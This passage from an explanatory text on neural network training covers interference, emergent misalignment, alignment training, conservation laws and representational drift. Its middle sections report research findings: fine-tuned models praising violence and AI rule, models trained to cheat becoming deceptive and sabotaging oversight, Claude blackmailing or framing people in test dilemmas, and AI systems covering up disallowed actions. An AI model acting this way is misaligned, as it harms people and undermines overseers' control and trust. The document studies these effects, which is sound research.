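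A network with three weights shows how learning one thing can change another prediction. The sight of the river is an input of 1, which produces a hidden activity v = w · 1. The network then predicts sound as a · v and smell as b · v. All three weights start at 1, so both predictions are 1. The true values are now 0 for sound and 1 for smell. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation lowers both w and a to 0.9. The prediction for sound falls to 0.81, which is closer to the true value, but the prediction for smell falls from the correct value of 1 to 0.9 because it also depends on w.

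Song and colleagues propose a rule called prospective configuration, in which the hidden activity changes before the weights do. It settles at the value that best fits both the input and the observed outputs, here by minimising

½(v − w)² + ½(0 − a · v)² + ½(1 − b · v)²

The solution is v = ⅔. With v held at that value, each weight then takes a step that reduces the remaining mismatches. This slightly lowers w and a but raises b, which compensates for most of the change in w. The prediction for smell falls by only 0.012, while the prediction for sound falls by 0.076. Under backpropagation, the predictions fell by 0.1 for smell and 0.19 for sound, so the side effect on smell was about three times as large relative to the change in sound.

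However, the rule can compensate only because the bear smelled the salmon that day. Suppose the bear also has a blocked nose, so the example contains no information about smell and the last term disappears. The hidden activity then settles at ½, nothing raises b, and the prediction for smell falls by 0.05 while the prediction for sound falls by 0.074. Relative to the fall for sound, the fall for smell is slightly larger than with backpropagation. Old tasks in a stream of new data are often in the same position, because the new examples contain no answers for them.

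Song and colleagues did report less interference between tasks in experiments with small networks, so the rule may have benefits that this example does not show. Nicholas Alonso and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning methods in this family approximate implicit gradient descent, which uses the gradient at the point where a step ends rather than where it begins. This changes the step but adds no information about earlier data.

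Shared weights therefore seem to be the more basic cause. They make interference possible under either rule, while the rule and the data affect how much occurs. Giving every task its own weights would prevent interference but also transfer, as in the split network.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes praised violence, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned in this sense, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

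In another version of the data, the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant supplies the same kind of code. Training on those examples did not produce the effect, so the model's broader behaviour depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and not only on the flawed code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. The effect also appeared when RL rewarded a model for wrong answers. Because a reward contains much less information than a written example, this suggests the broad behaviour was already easy for the model to reach.

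Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. One of these responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity made them less misaligned. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

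One hypothesis is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, or personas, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a persona that gives bad advice, because that persona makes all of those answers more likely. The persona also affects how the model answers everything else.

The one-step formula shows how such a persona could dominate the update. Suppose a model has no hidden layer and is trained on 100 prompts. Each prompt has its own feature with value 1, and all of them share a persona feature with value 0.2. If every error is −1, one step on the summed gradients with a learning rate of 0.01 raises each prompt's own weight by 0.01 and the persona weight by 0.2. The output rises by 0.05 for a training prompt and by 0.04 for a new prompt that has only the persona feature. The kernel between the new prompt and any one training prompt is only 0.04,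 but the effects of all 100 training prompts have the same sign and add up, as in erosion.

This also fits how quickly Wang and colleagues reversed the effect. Training on secure code for 35 small steps lowered the misalignment score to about 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. If a shared persona drives most of the behaviour, good examples on any subject should weaken that persona. Health advice was less effective at stopping the model from writing insecure code, presumably because writing such code depends partly on weights specific to code.

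A toxic persona explains only part of the misalignment. Several features related to sarcasm also influenced it, and different datasets produced different kinds of bad behaviour. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but for code it took 75%.

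### When good behaviour spreads

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as easily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tests that put Anthropic's model Claude in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. A different dataset, in which the user rather than Claude faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The advice data also led to better results on a broader set of alignment tests.

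The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining principles teaches the model more than examples of good conduct alone. The persona account offers a similar explanation, since almost any character could refuse without giving reasons, but a thoughtful explanation suggests a particular one. The experiments do not test that explanation directly.

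Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and they report that improvements from this training lasted through later RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes less encouraging results from a similar method. Documents about misaligned AI made OpenAI's model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so it's unclear which of these explains the different results.

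Anthropic's most obvious method, training on artificial dilemmas like the ones in the tests, also had a narrow effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey says Anthropic needs interpretability research partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

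### Predicting a side effect in advance

The one-step formula can explain why training on insecure code might affect how a model talks about politics, and why training on advice to users might affect Claude's own conduct. In both cases, the kernel between the two situations must be large enough, or enough small effects must add up. This explanation doesn't predict the result before training.

The exact kernel takes a lot of computation for a large model because it requires a gradient over all the weights for each output of interest. Ren and colleagues developed an approximation that takes less computation because it needs only forward passes. At the start of fine-tuning, it ranked the sizes of the effects fairly well but was no better than chance at predicting whether an effect would be helpful or harmful. After 100 training steps, it predicted this correctly about 70% of the time.

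They also used the approximation to choose which maths problems to train on. With 5% of the available data, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31.3% when trained on the chosen problems and 29.5% when trained on a random selection. With 1% of the data, random selection gave the higher score, 22.9% against 20.2%.

The formula is also limited to one small step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. The kernel changes as the weights change, so early measurements may not apply later. Over long training, these changes can even weaken the model's response to new examples, which is one possible cause of loss of plasticity. With Adam, each step also depends on the optimizer's stored averages, which the formula leaves out.

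The kernel calculation can also reveal a harmful side effect only if someone thinks to choose an affected question as the second input. Researchers could have calculated the kernel between flawed Python code and a question about ruling the world, but they had little reason to try that pair before Betley and colleagues' experiment.

Finally, the kernel depends on a model's earlier training as well as the current training data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then gave them ordinary alignment training on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

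## Why internal structure can move while outputs stay the same

Continued training can change a network internally long after its outputs have stopped improving. Outputs count as unchanged here if they only fluctuate around the same averages. Many settings of the weights give the same outputs, but a network moves from one to another only if something causes it to.

### A valley with a level floor

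For positive w and x, the two-weight network returns uwx. If the correct answer is always x, the loss is lowest wherever uw = 1. These settings form a curve through (2, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.5, 2). The curve is a minimum-loss set, which is a connected set of weight settings that all reach the same lowest loss.

If we picture the loss as height, the curve is the floor of a valley. When the weights leave the floor, the network makes an error and gradient descent moves them back toward it. The loss is constant along the floor, so gradient descent does not correct movement in that direction. At (2, 0.5), for the input x = 1, the curvature of the loss is u² + w² = 4.25 across the valley and zero along it.

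If r is the error, uwx − y, the gradient is (rwx, rux), which lies along (w, u). This is at right angles to (u, −w), the direction along the floor, which keeps uw constant. A gradient step can still move the weights along the floor because it has a finite length.

### How noisy labels move the weights

One step of SGD with learning rate η gives

u_new = u − ηrxw

w_new = w − ηrxu

Squaring both lines and subtracting, the terms −2ηrxuw cancel, which leaves

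u_new² − w_new² = (1 − η²r²x²)(u² − w²)

This is exact while the hidden unit is active. The quantity u² − w² measures the imbalance between the two weights. The error appears only as r², so the imbalance shrinks whether the output was too high or too low, unless the steps are so large that |ηrx| exceeds 1.

Suppose the network starts at (2, 0.5) and receives x = 1 at every step, with a label that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. With η = 0.1, a label of 2 moves the weights to (2.05, 0.7) and the output from 1 to 1.435. A label of 0 moves them to (1.95, 0.3) and the output to 0.585. The outputs move in opposite directions, but the imbalance falls from 3.75 to 3.7125 in both cases.

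When the errors have size 1, the imbalance is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, so it halves in about 69 steps. After 690 steps it is below 0.004 and the weights are near (1, 1). The hidden activity h for x = 1 has doubled from about 0.5 to about 1, while the output has kept fluctuating around 1.

These fluctuations are large at first, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.15, but the imbalance then takes about 6,900 steps to halve. At low learning rates, the internal change is therefore much slower than the output fluctuations, and noticing it takes a long run of data.

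If the labels are exact, r is zero at (2, 0.5) and neither weight moves, however many examples the network sees.

Weight decay also reduces the imbalance. If each step multiplies both weights by 1 − λ as well as subtracting the gradient step, the factor becomes

(1 − λ)² − η²r²x²

With exact labels and a decay of 0.2% per step, the imbalance halves in about 173 steps. The decay also makes the output slightly too small, and the gradient keeps correcting this error without ever removing it completely. At η = 0.1 and x = 1, the network settles with an output of about 0.98.

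### Conserved quantities and what breaks them

The imbalance is one quantity that training would preserve if its steps were infinitely small. This idealised version of gradient descent, in which the weights follow a continuous path downhill, is called gradient flow. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives such conserved quantities from three symmetries common in neural networks.

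Moving along a symmetry does not change the loss, so the gradient must be at right angles to that direction. For the rescaling symmetry, the direction is (u, −w), which is also the direction in which u² − w² rises fastest. A path that follows the gradient continuously therefore stays on a curve where the imbalance, u² − w², is constant. A finite step follows a straight tangent to that curve, which lies on the side where the weights are more equal.

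A layer followed by normalization, which brings its output to a standard size, has a different conserved quantity. Multiplying all its incoming weights by a positive constant has no effect on the output, so the gradient is at right angles to the list of weights itself. Gradient flow therefore preserves the length of that list. With a finite step, Pythagoras's theorem gives

new length² = old length² + η²‖g‖²

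so every step with a nonzero gradient makes the weights longer. Weight decay opposes this growth.

Some conservation laws still hold with finite steps. Many networks end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. As a result, the gradients for certain groups of weights add up to zero. The changes in any plain SGD step also add up to zero within each group, so the sum of its weights stays constant at any learning rate unless weight decay shrinks it.

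Kunin and colleagues tested formulas for all three cases on VGG-16, an image network, using an ordinary learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. The formulas matched the measured quantities almost perfectly over 100 passes through the data, even though the individual weights moved erratically. The formulas for the imbalance and the length require the size of the gradients during training, so they explain the motion but can't be used to forecast it from the starting weights alone.

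Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) showed in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that every conservation law comes from a symmetry, but some symmetries have no conserved quantity. In a two-layer linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, four independent symmetries leave the function unchanged, but gradient flow conserves only three quantities. Rotation of the hidden layer has no corresponding conserved quantity.

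A series of gradient steps on different examples can rotate the hidden layer even though no single gradient points along the rotation. A driver similarly moves a car sideways into a parking space by combining forward and backward movements.

### The law of balance

The formula for one noisy example also applies to a batch of several positive inputs, with rx replaced by its average over the batch. Independent errors partly cancel in this average, so a batch of ten shrinks the imbalance about a tenth as fast as a single example. For a gradient computed on the whole dataset, the average is zero at the minimum and the motion stops, even if the labels are noisy.

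*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) calls the general result the law of balance. The paper compares three ways of training a network with two weights and no ReLU. Gradient descent without noise preserved u² − w², SGD reduced it to zero, and gradient descent with random noise added directly to the weights made it wander increasingly far from its starting value. These results differ because noise from the data reaches the weights through the gradient, so it points in the direction that changes the network's output, while noise added to the weights also points in the direction that leaves the output unchanged.

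With more than one output, the balance point need not have equal weights. Suppose one hidden unit feeds two outputs through weights u₁ and u₂. If the label noise in each output is independent with variance 1, the expected change in u₁² + u₂² − w² at the minimum is

η²x²[2w² − (u₁² + u₂²)]

The motion stops when u₁² + u₂² = 2w², but weight decay pulls toward u₁² + u₂² = w². In a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, Ziyin and colleagues found that training balanced the gradient noise of the two layers exactly but the sizes of their weights only approximately.

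*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that each symmetry in a large class has an attracting balance point, usually a unique one. If training runs long enough to reach this point, the balance no longer depends on the initial weights. In a small network with tanh activations, SGD produced a hidden representation that matched the predicted balance, while gradient descent produced a very different one. The balance point can lie at infinity, in which case some weights keep growing.

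The paper also addresses whether finite steps or noise causes the balancing. Gradient flow is the only method considered that has no such balance point, so finite steps are arguably the essential cause. But in practice, networks reach balance much more easily with SGD than with full gradient descent. The factor 1 − η²r²x² is consistent with both observations, since it differs from 1 only if the step size and the error are both nonzero.

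Large steps can produce error even when the labels are exact. At a learning rate of 0.5, the stability threshold 2/η is 4, and the sharpness at (2, 0.5) for x = 1 is 4.25. Because the sharpness exceeds the threshold, any tiny error grows into an oscillation across the valley. The oscillation shrinks the imbalance until the sharpness is no higher than 4, which requires an imbalance of at most 3.46. The oscillation then dies out, and the imbalance stops changing.

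Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) derived this behaviour from the central flow in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, and all three of their test runs stopped at the limit. Their formula for ReLU networks holds only while the swings do not switch units on or off. In their longer ReLU runs, the swings switched units on or off in fewer than ten steps.

### Why label noise favours flat valleys

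The move from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) also reduces the sharpness, from 4.25 to 2 at x = 1. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for networks that fit their training data exactly but are trained with fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. Among the weights with zero training error, SGD settles only where the average squared length of the output's gradient is at a local minimum. In the two-weight network, this squared length is (u² + w²)x², which is smallest along the valley floor at u = w = 1.

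The mechanism resembles the one that lowers sharpness at the edge of stability, but here label noise, rather than a large learning rate, repeatedly pushes the weights away from the lowest-loss region.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explain how slowly the weights move along the valley floor in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. The weights typically sit at a distance of about √η from the floor, where η is the learning rate. The push along the valley depends on the square of that distance, so it is proportional to η, and each step multiplies the push by η again. Each step therefore moves the weights along the floor by an amount proportional to η², and a substantial move takes on the order of 1/η² steps. This is why a learning rate ten times lower made the imbalance take 100 times as long to halve.

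Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, showed that training with label noise behaves as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness with strength ησ²/B, where η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. Without label noise, SGD stops changing the weights once the network fits every example exactly.

The noise can also come from the data itself. If a dataset contains the same input with two different answers, no network can fit both, and choosing between the two copies at random has the same effect as a noisy label. This is common in text, because the same opening can continue in many ways. A language model's errors on individual tokens therefore persist even after its average loss stops falling.

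Noise from other data can instead make the loss sharper. Suppose the correct answer for the first of the two outputs above is always zero and only that output has noisy labels. Then u₁ stays near zero, and the expected change in the imbalance is roughly η²x²w² times the noise variance. This is positive, so w shrinks and u₂ grows, keeping the second output correct but eventually making the loss sharper. The 2024 paper by Ziyin and colleagues reports that SGD favours flatter solutions on some datasets and sharper ones on others.

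Motion along a minimum-loss set can also change the network's outputs, because settings with the same training loss can differ on other inputs. When Blanc and colleagues fitted a curve through a few points with a ReLU network, label noise reduced the curve's length from about 5.2 to about 4.3. The curve still passed almost through the points, so the outputs between them had changed. Only motion along a symmetry is certain to leave every output unchanged.

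### Random wandering

The motion toward balance has a preferred direction because some parts of the valley floor are sharper or noisier than others. Along a rotation of the hidden layer, every point can have the same sharpness and noise, so the weights may still move, but they wander at random rather than toward a particular orientation.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated this wandering for a network without activation functions. One weight matrix, U, maps the input x to the hidden activity h = Ux, and a second, W, maps h to the output. The network is trained to reproduce x, and its hidden layer has at least as many units as the input. Training continues indefinitely, one example at a time, with examples drawn from a fixed distribution. The loss includes a penalty of strength γ on the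 squared size of the weights.

The penalty favours balanced weights, so it removes the freedom to rescale. Rotating h and adjusting W to compensate still leaves the loss unchanged, so the networks with minimum loss are rotated copies of one network.

The penalty also keeps the weights moving. Without it, the network would reproduce every input perfectly and every gradient would be zero. The penalty makes the outputs slightly too small, and the gradient of the resulting error exactly cancels the penalty on average over the data, but not on individual examples. A large input produces a larger error, which increases the weights, while a small input produces too little error to offset the penalty, so the weights shrink. The leftover gradient for each example is proportional to γ.

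These leftover gradients push the weights off the minimum-loss set, and the average gradient pulls them back. The resulting fluctuation has a variance proportional to ηγ². The fluctuation changes the lengths of the hidden representations and the angles between them, but these changes average to zero over time.

While the weights are off the set, the gradient also has a small component along the set. This component is proportional to both γ and the distance from the set, and it slightly rotates the whole hidden representation. The direction of rotation varies from step to step and nothing rotates the representation back, so the small rotations accumulate as a random walk, or diffusion.

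The diffusion rate is half the average squared angle per step. Since each step multiplies the gradient by η, the rate scales as η²γ² times the variance of the distance, or η³γ⁴. For n independent inputs with variance 1, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that the representation of any one input diffuses at a rate of

η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

The rate is zero for n = 1, since a single direction has nothing to rotate into. According to the formula, a representation typically takes about 2 million steps to turn by 30 degrees with three inputs and η and γ both 0.1. With ten inputs, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, it takes about 60 billion steps. Halving the penalty slows the drift by a factor of about 16. The mechanism is real, but its speed depends so strongly on the training settings that we can't use the model to estimate how fast a practical network drifts.

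Representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly. If half of all examples are the same input and there are many input dimensions, the drift rate predicted by the formulas for that input is about 46% of the rate for the others. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov attribute this to the gradient, which tends to preserve what the network trains on most often. Experiments on the brain's smell-processing cortex also found slower drift for familiar smells.

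### Drift from inputs the network ignores

Weight penalties are only one source of leftover gradients. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, showed that inputs a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. One network in the study must reproduce n inputs through a hidden layer of p units. If p is smaller than n, the network learns to represent the p directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest.

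Most examples lie partly in the p learned directions and partly in the discarded ones, and such examples give a nonzero gradient even without a weight penalty. The discarded part produces an error that the network can't remove, and the learned part produces the hidden activity that multiplies this error in the gradient. An example that lies entirely in the learned directions has no error, and one that lies entirely in the discarded directions produces no hidden activity, so the gradient is zero in both cases.

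If the learned directions have variance 1 and the ignored ones have a small variance v, the drift rate is approximately

η³v²(p − 1)(n − p) / 32

The factor p − 1 reflects how much room there is for rotation, and n − p is the number of directions the network ignores. Drift is therefore fastest at intermediate values of p and vanishes when p equals n, because the network then has no error left. Pashakhanloo found the same rise and fall with handwritten digits reduced to 20 numbers each, and the drift disappeared when the hidden layer reached 20 units.

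In a network trained on correct answers with a weight penalty, ignored input directions add to the drift that the penalty causes. For 10 relevant directions and 100 ignored ones with a variance of 0.1, the formula gives a drift rate about 42% higher than with no ignored directions.

All these formulas describe linear networks. Pashakhanloo also trained a nonlinear network to report a position on a ring while ignoring several noisy inputs. Between 1.25 million and 5 million steps, hidden units changed which positions they responded to, although the network still reported the position almost perfectly. The similarity between the representations of any two positions stayed stable, as it would under a rotation. The drift was faster when the ignored inputs were noisier.

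Anything that reads a network's hidden activity from outside can fail when that activity changes, even if the network's outputs stay the same. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a linear decoder fitted to a network's initial representation rapidly got worse as the weights took a random walk among settings that all compute the same function. This shows that drift can worsen a decoder's performance, but not how quickly that would happen in ordinary training.

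### When drift should be absent

The same mechanisms predict when continued training should leave the internals in place. Once a network has reached its lowest loss, any one of the following should prevent lasting motion:

- The network fits every example exactly, the labels are consistent, and there is no weight penalty. Every gradient is then zero.
- Each step uses the gradient of the whole, unchanging dataset, with a learning rate below the stability threshold. Leftover gradients from individual examples then cancel before they reach the weights.
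- The lowest loss occurs at an isolated setting of the weights. With weight decay, the two-weight network has only one such setting, so its weights can fluctuate around it but have nowhere to wander.

Reaching a balance point stops only the directed motion, and random wandering along other symmetries can continue.

Large language models probably don't meet the first condition, a stream of new data rules out the second, and the third is hard to meet in a wide network. Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale each unit, but the parts of the network with rotational symmetry can still rotate.

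### How silent motion changes later learning

Weight changes that leave the current outputs the same can still affect later outputs, because networks that compute the same function can learn differently from the same example. For positive inputs, the tangent kernel of the two-weight network is (u² + w²)xx′, which falls from 4.25xx′ to 2xx′ as the weights move from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1).

Suppose the correct answer for x = 1 then changes from 1 to 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the output by 0.435 if the network is still at (2, 0.5), but only by 0.21 if it has moved to (1, 1). A developer could make up for the smaller change by raising the learning rate, because the limit for this input is 1 in the balanced network at (1, 1), compared with about 0.47 at (2, 0.5).

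With more hidden units, a single learning rate may not compensate for differences in how the weights are balanced. Take a network that adds two positive inputs, with a separate two-weight path for each. The first path has weights (2, 0.5) and the second has weights (1, 1). The network is then trained on the input (1, 1) with correct answer 3, which is 1 more than its output. One step raises its output for (1, 0) by 0.435 and its output for (0, 1) by only 0.21. If noise had moved the first path to (1, 1) beforehand, both would have risen by 0.21. The training example doesn't show how much of the increase should go to each input, so the split depends on the balance of the weights.

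Normalized layers can also become less responsive to updates. Doubling the length of the incoming weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Each step is then half as long while the weights are twice as long, so it turns their direction only about a quarter as much.

In a linear network like the one Pashakhanloo and Koulakov studied, rotating the hidden layer and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate leaves the tangent kernel unchanged. The original and rotated networks respond identically to every later SGD step, with or without weight decay, so this kind of drift affects only someone who reads the hidden activity. With Adam, the two networks' outputs can differ after one step on the same example, because Adam scales each weight's step separately and a rotation mixes the weights.

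## How far trained networks drift, and the cost of holding them still

A network that keeps training on one unchanging task can drift extremely slowly. A network that learns a series of new tasks can change internally much faster, because each task pushes the weights toward values that suit it. The network keeps its old answers only if the training method protects them, and some forms of protection make new tasks harder to learn.

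### Measuring drift

To measure drift, researchers keep a fixed set of test inputs, usually from the first task, and save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. They then run the inputs through every checkpoint and compare the activity. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) counts changes as drift only if performance holds steady and the changes accumulate rather than averaging out like noise.

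The simplest way to measure drift is to give the network the same input at two checkpoints and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. The cosine is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average. Both ignore overall size, so if every activation in a layer doubles, they stay at 1, even though an alarm set to a fixed level of activity would go off sooner.

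A second kind of measure compares the relations between inputs. At each checkpoint, researchers make a table of the cosines between the network's activity for every pair of test inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the row and column averages from two such tables, then takes the cosine between the tables. CKA is 1 if the activity at the two checkpoints differs only by a rotation, a swap of units or a rescaling of the whole layer.

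The two kinds of measure can disagree in either direction. If two hidden units swap activities, an input that used to produce (1, 0) now produces (0, 1). The cosine for that input is 0, but CKA is 1 because the relations between inputs haven't changed. If three inputs instead produce (10, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 1), and later produce (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 1), no input's activity has turned by more than 6 degrees, so every cosine is above 0.99. But CKA is only 0.25, because the second input's activity used to match the first's and now matches the third's.

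Researchers can also fit a classifier to the activity at one checkpoint and test it at another. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2024) did this in *Continual learning in artificial neural networks as a computational framework for understanding representational drift*, using small networks that learned six image tasks in a row. Both training methods they used kept accuracy on the first task stable. One method let the old tasks' output layers adjust as the hidden activity changed. The other kept those layers fixed and allowed only changes in hidden activity that did not affect their outputs.

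Correlations between checkpoints fell over time under both methods, and classifiers fitted at one stage did poorly at later stages. None of these measures reliably distinguished the two methods. The classifiers' failure under the second method is surprising, because the network's own output layer was a fixed classifier that kept working. The fitted classifiers had evidently relied on activity that the output layer did not use, so their scores overstated how much the drift mattered to the network.

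### What each method holds fixed

In experience replay, the developer stores some examples from each old task and mixes them into the training data for new ones. This protects performance on the stored examples, but the weights and hidden activity can still change in any way that keeps the network's answers to those examples correct.

Learning without forgetting protects outputs and needs no stored examples. Before each new task, the developer copies the network and records the copy's old-task outputs on the new task's inputs. Training then penalises the KL divergence between the updated network's old-task outputs and the recorded ones. This penalty constrains the old-task outputs only on the new inputs.

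Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects individual weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss of the new task:

loss = new-task loss + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how much the old task depends on that weight. Near a minimum it is equivalent to the second derivative of the old loss, and it can be computed from ordinary gradients. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for weights that matter more to the old task.

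The formula comes from probability theory. The old data make some weight settings more likely than others, and this probability distribution contains all the information the old task can contribute to learning the new one. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance from its centre, which gives the penalty.

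The model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ shows why the springs should differ in stiffness. Earlier, it learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), then 0 for (1, 1), which lowered its output for (1, 0) to 0.5. For squared error, Fᵢ is the squared input, so the first task gives F = (1, 0). EWC then holds θ₁ at 1 but leaves θ₂ free, and training reaches (1, −1), which fits both examples. If both springs had stiffness 1 and λ were 2, training would stop at (0.75, −0.25), and the model would output 0.75 instead of 1 for the first input and 0.5 instead of 0 for the second. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a network to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Equal springs reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC reduced forgetting and still let it learn the second task.

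But because EWC treats each weight separately, it also penalizes changes that don't affect the outputs. In the two-weight network at (2, 0.5), with x = 1, the Fisher information is w² = 0.25 for u and u² = 4 for w. Moving to (1, 1) leaves every output the same, yet the penalty is (λ/2)(0.25 × 1² + 4 × 0.5²) = 0.625λ. So we should expect EWC to suppress drift that replay would allow.

The last method anchors the representations themselves. The developer records the hidden activity for some old inputs and adds a loss term that penalises later departures from it, like the ½(h − 1)² term suggested earlier. The weights can still change without penalty if the activity for those inputs stays the same.

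### Drift across twenty image tasks and eighteen cognitive tasks

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested how much drift each method allows. For each method, they trained ten ResNet-18 networks, smaller relatives of the ResNet-50 image classifier, on 20 tasks in a row. Each task had five new classes of ImageNet photographs. After each task, they measured each network's activity in response to the same images from the first task.

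Without protection, the networks learned each new task but soon lost the earlier ones. Replay with 300 stored images per class gave the best overall retention, and the networks kept learning new tasks. But their activity in response to the first-task images drifted steadily, becoming less similar between two checkpoints as more tasks separated them. Learning without Forgetting gave intermediate retention and drift. EWC with a strong penalty kept the activity almost frozen, but the networks learned later tasks poorly.

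In the replay networks, CKA in the last three of the four stages of layers was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, although the correlations for individual images had fallen substantially. Much of the drift was therefore consistent with rotations and similar changes that preserve the relations between images. In the first stage, activity for individual images changed more slowly than in later stages, but CKA was only about 0.64 even between consecutive checkpoints. A large component shared by all the images could produce this combination, as the 10s did in the three-input example, though Si and Qin do not test that explanation.

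Si and Qin also trained recurrent networks with 256 hidden units on 18 cognitive tasks, such as responding toward a stimulus or away from it, making decisions and matching stimuli. At each checkpoint, they tested the networks on every task learned so far, and with replay, accuracy was almost always 0.95 or higher. It fell below that only briefly, such as on responding toward a stimulus just after the networks had learned to respond away from it.

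The hidden activity changed much more than the accuracy. The table gives its average correlation between checkpoints 17 tasks apart, the widest gap.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average activity over a trial | about 0.63 |
| The full pattern, all units at all times | 0.59 |
| Each unit's activity over the course of a trial | about 0.43 |

Units thus kept their average level of activity better than their timing. Someone could therefore report that similarity in the same networks "fell to 0.43" or "stayed at 0.63", depending on which of the two they measured.

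Si and Qin returned to the image networks to test the effects of preventing drift. During replay, they added a penalty that anchored first-task activity in the last two stages. Stronger anchoring reduced drift and left first-task accuracy unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. This is better evidence of a trade-off than the EWC result because only the strength of the anchor varied.

The comparison between methods is less conclusive. Si and Qin did not match the methods on retention of old tasks, learning of new ones, or distance the weights moved. They describe the comparison as qualitative and treat EWC as an example of near-freezing, not as a competitor on equal terms. A weaker EWC penalty might have allowed more learning and more drift. EWC and learning without forgetting did not work reliably enough in the recurrent networks to be compared there. The image networks also had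 the advantage of being given the task each test image came from, and the experiments did not vary the task order.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network whose weights are free to change can also become worse at learning new tasks. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is distinct from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old tasks.

Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it with a long series of simple tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 ImageNet photographs to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on 200 others. The pairs came in random order, so the tasks did not get harder on average. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about as accurate as a linear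 network with no hidden layers.

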